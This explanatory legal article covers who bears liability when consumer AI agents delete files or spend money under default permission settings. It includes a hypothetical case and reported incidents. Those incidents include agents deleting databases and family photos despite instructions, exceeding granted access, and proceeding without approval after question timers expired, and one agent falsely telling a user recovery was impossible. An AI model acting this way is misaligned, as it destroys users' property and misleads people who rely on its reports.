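# Liability for Damage Caused by Default Settings in Consumer AI Agents

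## AI agents, default settings and the law a claim draws on

Liability for damage caused by default settings in consumer AI agents concerns who bears the loss when an AI system harms someone's files, money or accounts under a setting that the person never chose. An agent is an AI system that can carry out actions, such as running commands or buying goods, as well as producing text. Its wrong actions take effect directly, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does damage only if somebody acts on it. American law has no separate body of rules for these losses, so a claimant has to rely on general contract law, tort law (which covers civil wrongs such as negligence) and consumer protection statutes.

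### What an agent can do

The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit describes most agents as a core model, a layer of tools that the model can call, and a memory of past interactions. The user states a goal in ordinary words, such as freeing up space on a laptop. The model breaks the goal into steps and writes the first one, often as a computer command. The surrounding software runs the command and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next step. An agent may stop after one step or run through hundreds.

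On a computer, an agent can read, edit, move and delete files and start other programs, usually with the same rights as the person who launched it. Files deleted by command generally skip the recycle bin, so small errors can cause serious losses. In online accounts, agents either work through the browser, reading a page and pressing its buttons, or connect to the service directly. Frankfurt Kurnit's examples include agents that complete purchases, cancel unused subscriptions and rebook a flight when a cheaper one appears.

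In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else with that person's authority. Marketing software as an agent does not make it a legal agent, but courts may borrow questions from agency law, such as whether the user authorised a purchase or approved it afterwards. One court has already drawn on agency law in a discrimination case against the software company Workday. The business news site PYMNTS reports that the court let claims proceed on the theory that an AI screening tool had functioned as an agent of the employers who used it.

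### Permission modes

A permission mode is the setting that decides which of an agent's actions need the user's approval first. It applies after the model proposes a step and before that step runs. Modes range from asking the user before every action to no check at all, and Frankfurt Kurnit considers the difference enormously important for authority and liability.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a well-documented example. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* states that in Manual mode the agent can read files freely but needs approval for most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. The classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude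 Code* (2026). When an action is blocked, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in one session, the program returns to manual approval.

The most permissive mode, bypassPermissions, runs almost everything without any check. Anthropic recommends it only for isolated containers and virtual machines, which are walled-off computing environments. One intermediate mode allows file edits and common file commands but requires approval for most other commands. Another runs only the tools that the user approved in advance.

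Other companies use different names for their modes. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has an Auto-review mode and a Full Access mode, and Google's Antigravity has had a "turbo" mode. The labels can mislead even within one product. In Claude Code's settings files, the value `default` means Manual mode, although new sessions on an individual subscription normally start in auto mode. A claimant who finds `default` in such a file therefore has evidence of Manual mode, but not of the factory setting.

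Unreviewed damage is loss from an agent's action that no person checked before it took effect. Auto mode and bypassPermissions can both lead to it. Manual mode mostly rules it out, at least formally, because the user approved the action. Many users approve by reflex (Anthropic found that they approve 97% of the prompts in Claude Code), but even a careless approval shifts the dispute from the provider's setting to the user's own conduct.

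### Why the default matters

A default is the setting that applies unless the user changes it. Most people keep the defaults, so in practice the provider (the company that supplies the AI tool) chooses the permission mode for most of its customers. Programmers are a partial exception. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypassPermissions, a mode the user has to select.

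If a user turned the checks off, the provider can hold that choice against them. A user who never opened the settings menu can instead argue that the provider decided to let the agent act alone. The provider will answer that the menu was always available. How much weight that answer deserves is one of the main disagreements in this area, and it depends heavily on what the provider told its customers and when.

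An update can also change a default. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for Claude Code subscribers who had not set a preference. Five months earlier, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) had described approval of every file write and command as "a safe default". Google faces a lawsuit over a comparable switch. According to the National Law Review's summary of the complaint, the plaintiffs allege that Google first offered Gemini AI features in Gmail, Chat and Meet to users who opted in, then turned them on for all accounts around October 10, 2025.

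*Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) groups that suit with *Khan v. Figma*, in which customers of a design-software company object that it opted them into AI training after a change of terms. Farley and Saladrigas, who are lawyers, conclude that unannounced default settings may expose companies to claims. However, both suits concern the use of people's data, not anything an agent destroyed.

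### What people lose

Lost files are the most familiar kind of damage. Mathews's *Your AI Just Deleted Everything. Now What?* lists a case in which an agent erased a photographer's entire drive, and Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports the loss of a year of lecture notes. Deletion may be easy to prove in such cases, but the value of the files is often hard to establish because personal photographs and private notes have no market price.

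Financial losses are easier to measure. An agent can buy the wrong item, pay twice or cancel something the user wanted to keep. A user can also lose an account if the platform locks them out because of what the agent did there, and a small business may lose its customers as a result.

An agent can also harm a third party, someone other than its user or provider, for example by sending out private information or breaking into another company's systems. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over an alleged attack by 700 of its agents on another company's systems. Unlike users, third parties never accepted the provider's terms, which helps their claims.

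### An invented case

Ruth, a hypothetical consumer in California, has paid $20 a month for ten months, or $200 in total, for an AI agent on her home laptop. The agent's default was to ask before changing or deleting anything, and she never opened the settings. Then an update replaces that default with an automated check. The next morning, Ruth asks the agent to free up space on the laptop and goes out. The agent issues a command to delete the folder that holds her family photos. The automated check allows the command, and it runs before any person sees it. A data recovery firm charges Ruth $900 and recovers half of the photos.

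The $900 is an out-of-pocket cost. The $200 is a possible refund, though the provider will point out that the agent worked well for most of the ten months. The other half of the photos is gone, and a court would have to decide whether that loss has any monetary value. It remains open whether the update came with a notice that Ruth dismissed, and the answer could change the outcome under more than one legal theory.

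### Contract, tort and consumer protection

Ruth accepted the provider's terms when she signed up. To win a contract claim, she has to show that the provider broke a promise, either one in those terms or one that the law adds to a sale, and that the breach caused her a loss. A written assurance that the agent would ask before deleting files would help her greatly. The terms may also protect the provider, since standard terms commonly send disputes to a private arbitrator, limit what the provider must pay and disclaim any promise that the product is safe. Frankfurt Kurnit notes, however, that a contract cannot always override statutory duties or remove the basic tort duties that a company owes to third parties.

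Tort law applies whether or not anyone promised anything. To prove negligence, Ruth would have to show that the provider failed to take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable harm and that this failure caused her loss. Legal experts in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect negligence to be the main claim when autonomous agents break into computer systems, and the same reasoning applies to deleted files. The article also describes California's Assembly Bill 316, which prevents a company that developed or used an AI system from escaping liability by blaming the technology. The company may still dispute causation or argue that others were at fault.

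Product liability, also part of tort, looks at the product more than at the company's conduct. Ruth would argue that the new default made the agent defective, or that the provider failed to warn her. The law firm Jones Walker reports that early rulings have let such theories against AI products past the pleading stage, at which a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. Her main obstacle is the economic loss rule, under which a claimant can usually recover purely financial loss in contract but not in negligence or product liability. Her claim therefore depends largely on whether the erased photos count as damaged property.

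A consumer protection statute forbids unfair or deceptive business practices and often lets consumers sue. A claim concerns what the provider told its customers or concealed from them, and whether its practice was fair. Two California statutes matter most. The Consumers Legal Remedies Act allows damages for listed deceptive practices. The Unfair Competition Law offers private claimants only an injunction (a court order to stop a practice) and restitution (the return of money the defendant took). Under the second statute, Ruth might get back some of her $200 but not the $900, because the $900 went to the recovery firm. Four nonprofit groups sued five AI developers under the same law in November 2026, and Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) therefore asks for an injunction and no damages.

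A lawyer's fees would soon exceed $1,100 under any of these theories. A class action makes claims this small worth bringing by letting a few people sue on behalf of many with the same complaint. If the update had hurt 5,000 customers as badly as it hurt Ruth, their combined claim would be $5.5 million. A court must first certify the class, which means ruling that the members' cases are alike enough to proceed as one. A default helps because the provider chose one setting for everybody, but what each agent then did and what each customer lost will vary a good deal.

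Subscribers have already brought this kind of claim against AI companies over simpler grievances. Law360's *Anthropic Lied About Pricier Plans, Claude Max Users Say* covers a complaint that costly plans gave far less usage than Anthropic advertised. Law360's *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim* covers a suit closer to Ruth's position, because those users object to a change the company made mid-subscription without notice.

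### No reported ruling yet

As of early December 2026, no reported court ruling addresses a consumer's claim for damage that an AI agent caused under a default setting, although a small claims judgment or private arbitration award could exist without press coverage. Wilk Auslander's *AI and the Law Series overview* says courts are "just beginning" to answer the broader question of who is responsible for harm caused by an autonomous system.

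Neither of the two nearest pending suits fits Ruth's facts well. Bot Mutiny's *Man Sues Meta After Muse AI Agent Linked Pages Disabled* (2026) describes a $75,000 claim by Joe Thomas, a South Carolina business owner, against Meta, which disabled his Facebook pages after he connected its Muse agent to them. Thomas was the agent's own user and says he lost at least $25,000 worth of work, but Meta's content moderation caused the damage, reportedly because it misidentified the agent as a hacker. In the Gemini suit against Google, which the plaintiffs renewed in August according to MLex's *Gmail users file amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026), Gmail users complain that Gemini tracked their messages but do not allege that it deleted any.

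The Gemini case has nonetheless produced the closest ruling so far. On July 7, 2026, a federal court in California dismissed an earlier version of the complaint, *Thele v. Google*, for lack of standing, the constitutional requirement that a plaintiff in federal court has suffered a concrete injury. The plaintiffs had described what Gemini could have read but, as Wen explains on the blog Inside Class Actions, had not identified any personal data that it actually accessed or used. Ruth could easily show a concrete injury, since she has an empty folder and a $900 invoice. But the court also refused to consider an injunction, partly because the plaintiffs could remove any future risk by turning the feature off. Ruth can switch her agent back to asking first, so a federal court might well refuse to order the old default restored.

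## Establishing what the agent did and which setting allowed it

The Gmail users in *Thele v. Google* initially lost because they could not say which data Gemini had used. Ruth similarly has to show how her folder became empty. Most of the evidence is on the damaged laptop or the provider's servers, and some of it may disappear within weeks. She cannot recreate it by repeating her request, because a model may respond to the same words with different commands, and the provider may have replaced the model by then.

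### Securing the evidence

Ruth should first stop using the disk. Deleting a file usually removes the computer's record of where the file is but leaves the contents in place until new data overwrites them. Any download, software update or further agent session can destroy photos that a recovery firm might have saved. Solid-state drives often clear deleted areas on their own, so she should shut the laptop down promptly. She can use another device to check whether a cloud service holds older copies, which many services keep for only about a month.

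Next she needs the session transcript and the command log. The transcript contains her request and the model's replies, and the log lists the commands that ran, with their times and results. Some programs keep both in one file. According to OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, Codex stores each conversation as a log, which other software can read without reopening the conversation. Once someone sends a new message there, the file's timestamp changes. Ruth should therefore copy the record before she asks the agent what went wrong. Since the record is probably on the same disk as the photos, it is safest to have the recovery firm copy the whole disk first and extract the transcript from that copy.

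Ruth should also write down the software version and copy the settings. The version number shows which default applied, and an automatic update can change the version the next time the program starts. Settings may be spread over several files. For Codex, OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* lists one configuration file in the user's home folder and another in the project folder. Codex can show the combined settings, but a session can also start with its own approval policy, so the files alone do not prove which rule applied. Ruth should save that day's versions of the provider's help pages, release notes and terms of service, which may set a short deadline for opting out of arbitration.

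The $900 invoice proves what Ruth paid, and a short report from the recovery firm can help show that the agent caused the loss. If the firm finds that the photos vanished at 10:42 and the log contains a delete command at the same time, the link is hard to dispute. The report should also record whether later use of the laptop overwrote anything. Ruth's subscription receipts support the possible $200 refund.

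Last, Ruth should write to the provider. Her letter should identify her account, the time of the session, the software version and the loss, and ask the company to preserve its own records. The most useful of these, which only the provider is likely to have, are the automated check's decision on the delete command, the date her account received the new default, and any record that a notice appeared on her screen and that she dismissed it.

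In federal court, a party must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, and a clear letter makes it hard for the provider to deny that it foresaw one. If the provider then loses electronic records because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, and no other source can replace them, the judge can order measures to repair the harm to Ruth's case. The judge may tell a jury to presume that the lost records were unfavourable to the provider only if it meant to deprive her of them. Ruth has the same duty, so she should not wipe the laptop. She should also keep her account open, because closing it could delete records the provider holds.

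### The four facts to prove

Ruth must prove each fact on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely true than not.

She starts by establishing that the agent, and not a synchronisation program or another member of the household, issued the command that emptied the folder. The log should show this, and the transcript should show what led up to it. The programmer Simon Willison distinguishes accidents, in which an agent deletes the wrong files on its own, from prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that the agent reads. In a prompt injection case, the provider could blame the attacker, and the dispute would then be about whether the product should have resisted the attack.

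She then has to prove which setting was in force at the moment of deletion. A screenshot taken a week later may show a different one. The names of settings also change. Anthropic introduced the name "Manual" for Claude Code's `default` mode only in July 2026, and a settings file may now use either word.

The settings file can help show who chose that setting. If it contains no entry for the setting, the program normally applied that version's default, which the provider chose. An entry suggests that someone chose the setting, but a program can also write one when a user clicks through a notice, so the notice matters a great deal in Ruth's case. If she pressed "Got it" under a clear explanation of the new check, the provider will say that she agreed to it. If the notice mentioned only "improvements", or never appeared, her claim is much stronger.

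Finally, Ruth must show that review by a person would have prevented the loss. California's standard test is whether the conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm, and it normally isn't if the same harm would have happened without it. Ruth has a strong argument because she was out of the house. Under the old default, the request would have stayed on the screen until she came back, with the photos intact. The provider can reply that users approve nearly every prompt they see. Ruth's own transcripts from the previous ten months are better evidence than that average because they show whether she ever refused a request.

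The wording of the permission request also matters, because people approve harmful commands when the request misdescribes them. In February 2026, the investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for everyday computer work, to tidy his wife's desktop. According to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*, the agent asked permission to delete what it called temporary Microsoft Office files, and Davidov agreed. The deletion also removed years of family photos.

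*Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes an unverified case from September 2026 that raises the same difficulty. A developer told a Claude Code agent to change only a test copy of some files, and the agent reportedly deleted about 48,000 originals in 103 seconds. The copy apparently contained a Windows directory junction, which looks like a folder but links to another one. A person reviewing the command might have seen only the name of the test copy and approved it. Ruth's claim is therefore strongest if her old permission mode would have displayed the full command, including the name of the photo folder.

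### The 60-second timer of July 2026

A July 2026 change to Claude Code shows how much can depend on which version was running. In its developer documentation, Anthropic distinguishes two situations in which the program stops for the user. One is a request for permission, for example to delete files. The other is a clarifying question, such as which database a new project should use.

On July 1, Anthropic released Claude Code version 2.1.198, which put a 60-second time limit on clarifying questions. If the user didn't answer in time, the program sent the model a message that the user might be away and that it should proceed on its best judgment. Permission requests had no time limit. nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* (2026), which summarises a technical analysis by the developer Olaf Alders, adds that the countdown appeared only in the last 20 seconds,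 so until then the question looked as if it would wait indefinitely. If a user answered part of a longer question and stepped away, the program submitted the partial answer and the model guessed the rest.

Anthropic's release notes for *v2.1.198* list more than thirty changes but omit the new time limit on some of the agent's questions. They do mention that some background agents would now upload finished code as a draft "instead of stopping to ask". Because Anthropic announced that it had removed one question but not that it had put a time limit on others, a claimant could argue that the company understood why such changes matter to users.

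A user named Aleksey Nogin filed a public complaint the next day, which drew 384 thumbs-up reactions and 143 comments by nocode.tech's count. At first, users could turn off the timer only with an undocumented environment variable (a setting stored outside the program's ordinary configuration), which they learned about from one another. In version 2.1.200, which Anthropic released around July 3, questions waited indefinitely unless the user chose a time limit.

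Thariq, an engineer on the Claude Code team, later took responsibility on the forum Hacker News. Thariq explained that unanswered questions had been blocking long-running jobs and that colleagues had liked the timer in internal use. But the release "did not meet our bar", Thariq said, and the timer should have been optional and listed in the changelog. Thariq had not designed the questions as a safety gate but recognised that some users treated them as one.

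That last remark could help a future claimant show that Anthropic knew, at least from July 2026, that users relied on questions for protection. Under the federal rules of evidence, an employee's statement about matters within their job can generally be used against the employer. California's rule is narrower and usually requires that the speaker had authority to speak for the company. The reversal itself is less useful, because courts generally do not let a claimant prove negligence with evidence of a later repair. Allowing that would discourage companies from making repairs. The release notes can still show what the default was before the reversal.

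Users complained that the agent made decisions for them while they were still thinking. *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026) describes the agent answering its own question three times in one day while the user was at the keyboard. The post is dated July 9, about six days after Anthropic changed the default, so the writer was probably using an outdated version. The release date of a fix therefore does not prove which behaviour a particular user had.

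If a user lost a file, the timer would matter only under certain permission modes. In Manual mode, the agent could answer its own question when the time ran out, but it would still need permission for most commands, including a deletion. In auto mode or bypassPermissions, the clarifying question might be a person's only chance to intervene. A claimant would have to show that the agent asked a question, that the time ran out, and that the model's choice led to the deletion. The July complaints mostly concern unwanted choices and wasted work.

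Logs can also be wrong about who answered a question. Classmethod's *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, written two days after the reversal, reports that the timer adopts whichever option is selected in the dialog when time runs out. Such an answer could look like the user's own. *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a June 2026 thread on the support forum of Cursor, a rival programming tool, describes a worse problem. When a user left questions open until they timed out, the program sent the model a message beginning "Questions skipped by the user", although the user had skipped nothing. Several people replying to Thariq also complained that clicking the Claude Code window to bring it to the front could select an answer. A log entry recording the user's choice is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that the user made it.

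### Did Codex have a similar timer?

OpenAI's Codex had a comparable timer, although the available accounts come from outside the company. *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (Mercer, 2026) traces it to an optional field that the model can attach to a question. If the field is present, the program may settle the question when the stated time expires, and users saw this happen after 60 seconds in Codex's planning mode. As of July 31, 2026, OpenAI offered no switch to disable the timer. Mercer is a pen name used by a company that sells add-ons for such agents, but readers can repeat the guide's test, which is to ask a harmless question and wait 75 seconds.

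Users' reports differ, possibly because they used different versions of the product. One commenter on Hacker News wrote that OpenAI refused to let users disable the limit, while another remembered a similar feature that soon vanished from the Codex extension for a code editor. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a September test version in which the agent carries on with other work while its questions wait for an answer. In February, *While planning, agent questions timing out resulted in agent writing code* had already described a Cursor agent that began writing code without permission after the timer on its questions ran out. Cursor's staff called it a known issue.

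Ruth could use this history to show that the industry knew the danger of treating silence as consent. Her provider could cite the same history to argue that timed questions were common practice. Common practice is relevant to negligence, but it does not excuse a careless practice.

### Real losses compared

Five widely reported incidents involve deleted files or databases. The first two happened in 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's agent when it deleted his live database, even though he had told it to make no further changes. Later that year, Google's Antigravity erased a photographer's entire D: drive when asked to clear a project's temporary files.

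The other three happened in 2026 and involved Claude models. Davidov's case involved about 15 years of family photos, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*. In nine seconds, PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental businesses, lost its live database and the backups stored with it. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane (lifeof_jer), identifies the agent as Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. On November 4, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes. When he came back from lunch, his current syllabus and a year of notes were gone.

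| Loss | Setting or access | Immediate cause | Recovery | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemkin's database (Replit) | No automatic separation between test and live data | Agent ignored a written instruction | A rollback restored the data | Lemkin; Replit promised a refund |
| Photographer's drive (Antigravity) | Turbo mode, which ran commands without asking | Delete command aimed at the whole drive | Recovery software failed on photos and videos | The photographer |
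| Family photos (Cowork) | Agent asked permission and Davidov agreed | Agent deleted the wrong folder | Apple Support helped restore them from iCloud | Davidov, in time and worry |
| PocketOS's database (Cursor) | Access to the live system | Agent deleted a storage volume | PocketOS got the data back | PocketOS and its customers |
| Baude's notes (Claude) | Undisclosed | Unknown | Dropbox's version history | Baude, in time |

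Only the photographer's loss appears to have been permanent. Replit's promised refund is the only known payment by a provider, and it was for the price of the service, not the value of the data. The largest business cost came from the interruption at PocketOS, which lasted over 30 hours according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*.

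None of the five is a clear case of damage under a default permission mode. The photographer was using a mode that lets the agent act without approval. Davidov approved the deletion, at least formally. Cross notes that Baude has not disclosed which Claude product he used, so outsiders cannot tell whether a default played any part. Replit comes closest, because its product did not automatically separate test work from live data. The company announced such a separation afterwards. Ruth's is a clearer case than any of these, because she never touched the setting and nobody asked her anything.

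Several causes can also combine, as they did at PocketOS. The agent found an access token, a kind of digital key, that gave access to more of the system than the company had realised. It used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, which also deleted the recent backups. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that Crane blamed Railway's infrastructure as well as the agent. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* adds that PocketOS had let the agent work on live infrastructure when the company could have kept it in a test environment. A court would have to divide responsibility among the toolmaker, the model's developer, the hosting company and PocketOS. Fewer parties could be responsible in Ruth's case, though her provider may have licensed the underlying model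 from another company.

### Why an agent's apology proves little

Agents often apologise when a user confronts them. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude told Baude it had deleted his files "through my own carelessness". The PocketOS agent listed the safety rules it had broken. These texts read like confessions, so a claimant will want to submit them as evidence.

An agent's own explanation of what it did is weak evidence of cause. A language model writes the explanation after the event, mainly from the conversation, and has no reliable record of the internal computation that produced the earlier command. An angry question also makes an apology more likely, whatever the cause. If a faulty file link or a bug in the surrounding software caused the deletion, the model may still attribute it to its own judgment. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised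 readers to treat the details of that incident with caution for this reason. Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore his database, and he then restored it.

An apology can still include checkable facts. In a screenshot described by Futurism, Claude told Davidov that its script had run `rm -rf`, a command that deletes a folder and everything in it, on what it took to be an empty folder. The command log would confirm or refute that statement, but it couldn't do the same for a claim of "carelessness".

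An agent's apology also probably does not count as an admission by the provider. Thariq was an employee describing their own work, but no employee writes or approves an agent's reply to an individual user. The provider can fairly say that the software produces apologies whether or not the company is at fault. Ruth should keep the apology with the rest of the transcript but build her case on the log, the settings and the recovery report.

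### The user's own share of the blame

California courts reduce negligence and product liability awards in proportion to the claimant's own fault. If a jury found Ruth 30% responsible because she kept the only copy of her photos on one laptop, her $900 would fall to $630. Contract law does not usually divide damages by percentage. Instead, the court asks whether the broken promise caused the loss and whether the loss was a foreseeable result, so the provider might argue that nobody expects a household to keep irreplaceable photos in one place.

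Backups affect both the size of a claim and the user's share of the blame. Baude recovered everything from a backup, so he has little left to claim except his time. Ruth had no backup, so her loss is larger, but the provider can blame her for part of it. Her share will depend on what an ordinary user would have done and what the provider advised. A prominent instruction to back up files before using the agent would weaken Ruth's claim more than a sentence deep in the help pages would. Many people keep family photos without a second copy, and the provider could have foreseen that.

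Ruth has a separate duty to limit her loss after the deletion. She cannot claim compensation for harm she could have avoided by taking reasonable steps, but the provider must prove that she failed to take them. If she had kept using the laptop for two weeks, the provider could argue that she destroyed the half of the photos that the firm failed to recover. Reasonable steps might include contacting a cloud service as well as a recovery firm. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that standard recovery tools failed in Davidov's case before Apple Support helped. The agent's transcript may also help restore text files. One commenter on Hacker News rebuilt a deleted programming project from old agent conversations. Ruth can generally claim the $900 she spent because it was for a reasonable attempt to limit the damage, even though the attempt only half succeeded.

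Changing a default setting usually harms a user's claim more than failing to keep a backup, because it weakens the causal link between the provider's default and the damage as well as supporting an argument that the user was at fault. The photographer who used Turbo mode and a Claude Code user who selected bypassPermissions and then lost files on an ordinary laptop would both face this problem, the latter because Anthropic advises using that mode only in isolated environments. The claim may survive if the provider described the mode misleadingly, or if the program did something that even that mode should have blocked.

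Ruth did not change any settings. The provider can argue that she had no backup, that she dismissed a notice, if there was one, and that she left the agent running while she was out. The last argument is weak because the automated check exists so that people can leave an agent to work alone. A provider that makes the check the default can hardly call it careless to use the product that way.

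## Arbitration clauses and class-action waivers

Ruth can probably prove what happened to her photos with the log, the settings file and the recovery report, but the terms she accepted at sign-up may still prevent a judge from hearing her case. An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and a class waiver removes the right to bring or join a class action. The class waiver could hurt her more, because few lawyers would take an individual case over $1,100.

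### What the current terms require

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) contain both an arbitration clause and a class-action waiver. Users outside Europe must take almost any dispute about the service to binding arbitration and may bring claims only as individuals. Before filing a claim, users must notify the company through the form at OpenAI's *Informal Dispute Resolutions* and allow 60 days for a settlement. The legal deadline for the claim pauses in the meantime. Individual claims in small claims court are exempt, and new users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of creating their account.

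Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) contain no arbitration clause or class-action waiver. They require disputes to be heard exclusively in the state or federal courts in San Francisco. The terms took effect on October 8, 2025, and still applied in July 2026. According to Anthropic, they also cover Claude Code and Claude Cowork when a customer uses either product through a Free, Pro or Max plan.

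Some automated summaries wrongly report that Anthropic requires individual arbitration. One is ConductAtlas' *Mandatory Arbitration and Class Action Waiver*, an entry on a website that tracks company terms. According to a note in the entry, the analysis used a truncated copy of the terms and inferred the clause from context. Another entry, ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Claude · Claude.ai Terms of Service* (2026), displays the supposed wording of the clause, with New York as a possible location for hearings, but no such wording appears in Anthropic's terms. A claimant who trusted either entry might give up on a class action that the contract allows.

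Anthropic's conduct in court is consistent with its terms. A company with an arbitration clause usually invokes it at the start of a case. When Claude subscribers brought a proposed class action over usage limits, Anthropic instead argued that they had misread its promises, as Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates* reports. In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in California narrowed the case but let it continue, according to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*.

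SpaceXSI, which now offers the Grok chatbot, sends disputes to courts in Tarrant or Wichita County, Texas, under its *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on October 27. If a court refuses to enforce that choice, the dispute goes to arbitration. The class-action waiver applies in court and in arbitration, and it extends to claims against affiliated companies, including X and Cursor. X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the social network, starting October 9.

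Cursor has apparently moved in the same direction. ConductAtlas (2026) reports that in August the company replaced arbitration with mandatory litigation in two Texas counties. This entry is more credible than those on Anthropic because it fits SpaceXSI's terms, which name Cursor as an affiliate. A Cursor user should still check the dispute resolution section of the *Terms of Service* of Anysphere, Cursor's maker.

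Microsoft's general consumer agreement has required individual arbitration for years, while Google's and Meta's have required American users to bring disputes in California courts. All three companies publish separate terms for some products, so a user of Meta's Muse agent, for example, would need to find out which document applied on the day of the loss.

| Provider | Where disputes go | Class waiver | Opt-out |
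|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Arbitration or small claims court | Yes | Within 30 days of creating the account, or of a change to the arbitration terms |
| Anthropic | Courts in San Francisco | No | Not needed |
| SpaceXSI (Grok) | Courts in two Texas counties; arbitration as a fallback | Yes | None |
| X | Texas courts; arbitration as a fallback | Yes | None announced |
| Cursor | Courts in two Texas counties, according to ConductAtlas | Yes, at least for users who also accepted Grok's terms | Unclear |

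Ruth's provider is fictional, so its terms could follow any of these approaches. If they resemble Anthropic's, she can go straight to court, alone or with others. The rest of this section mostly assumes they resemble OpenAI's, which are less favorable to her.

### Why courts enforce class waivers

The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes a written agreement to arbitrate enforceable unless the claimant has a ground that would defeat any contract, such as fraud. If a customer sues anyway, the company files a motion to compel arbitration. When the judge grants it, the lawsuit stops and an arbitrator decides the case. A court can overturn the award only for a few serious reasons, such as corruption, and not for an ordinary mistake of law.

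In *Discover Bank v. Superior Court* (2005), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce class-action waivers in standard consumer contracts where a company had allegedly cheated large numbers of customers out of small sums. The US Supreme Court overturned that rule in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a dispute over $30.22 in sales tax on phones that AT&T advertised as free. The court held, by five votes to four, that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides state rules that enforce arbitration clauses only if they allow class proceedings. The majority reasoned that class proceedings make arbitration slower and more formal, and expose the company to a huge award with almost no right of appeal. Justice Breyer, dissenting, doubted that any rational lawyer would take on a claim as small as the Concepcions'.

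In *American Express v. Italian Colors Restaurant* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected the remaining argument about cost. A group of merchants accused American Express of breaking antitrust law. Each could recover at most $38,549, but the expert evidence needed to prove the claim would cost at least several hundred thousand dollars. The Court still enforced the class waiver, reasoning that federal law guaranteed the merchants a right to pursue their claims, but not a procedure that made the claims worth the expense. Justice Kagan objected in dissent that the decision let a company with market power use its contract to escape liability for abusing that power.

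After these two rulings, Ruth must show a defect in the contract itself to defeat a class waiver in an arbitration clause, not just that no lawyer would bring a $1,100 claim.

Both decisions depend on the Federal Arbitration Act, which does not protect a class waiver that applies in court. That could matter for SpaceXSI and X, whose terms now send disputes to court first. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act gives consumers a right to bring class actions and voids any waiver of the rights it grants. A California judge could refuse to enforce SpaceXSI's waiver against a claim under that statute. SpaceXSI would reply that the case belongs in Texas under Texas law, so the parties would probably first dispute where the case should be heard.

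### Opting out in time

The simplest way to avoid an arbitration clause is to opt out by the deadline, because this requires no argument about fairness. OpenAI's users opt out by filling in a form. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force Arbitration in SuperGrok Auto-Renewal Class Action* (2026) reports that an earlier version of Grok's terms required an email within 30 days of creating the account. Someone who opts out should keep a dated copy of the form or email, since the company may later have no record of it.

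Most people learn about the deadline long after it has passed. Ruth signed up ten months before the deletion, so she missed the initial deadline by about nine months. Under OpenAI's terms, a new 30-day period begins when a change to the arbitration terms takes effect, but an update to the agent's default permission mode would not start one. If Ruth's provider changed both at about the same time, she may still have a few days or weeks to opt out. Doing so might achieve less than she hopes, because under OpenAI's terms a user who rejects an update remains subject to the last arbitration terms they accepted.

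Opting out of arbitration may not cancel the class waiver. OpenAI's opt-out covers "arbitration", while the class waiver is a separate paragraph that applies to all disputes. OpenAI could argue that a customer who opted out may sue in court only individually. The customer would have a good answer, because a waiver that is no longer part of an agreement to arbitrate loses the protection of *Concepcion*. Opting out is free and leaves more options for anyone still within the deadline.

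### Whether the user agreed at all

If Ruth missed the deadline, she can next argue that she never agreed to arbitrate. The company has to prove that a contract exists, and a judge decides whether one does before any arbitrator gets involved. In California, the company must show that its website gave reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms and that the user did something that unambiguously signalled agreement.

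Courts distinguish several designs for getting users to agree to online terms. A clickwrap requires the user to expressly accept the terms by ticking a box or pressing a button, and courts usually enforce it. A browsewrap only posts the terms somewhere on the site, and courts usually don't enforce it. Many AI companies use a sign-in wrap, which places a sentence such as "by continuing, you agree to our terms" near the button that creates the account. Whether it binds the user depends on details such as the size of the text and the label on the button.

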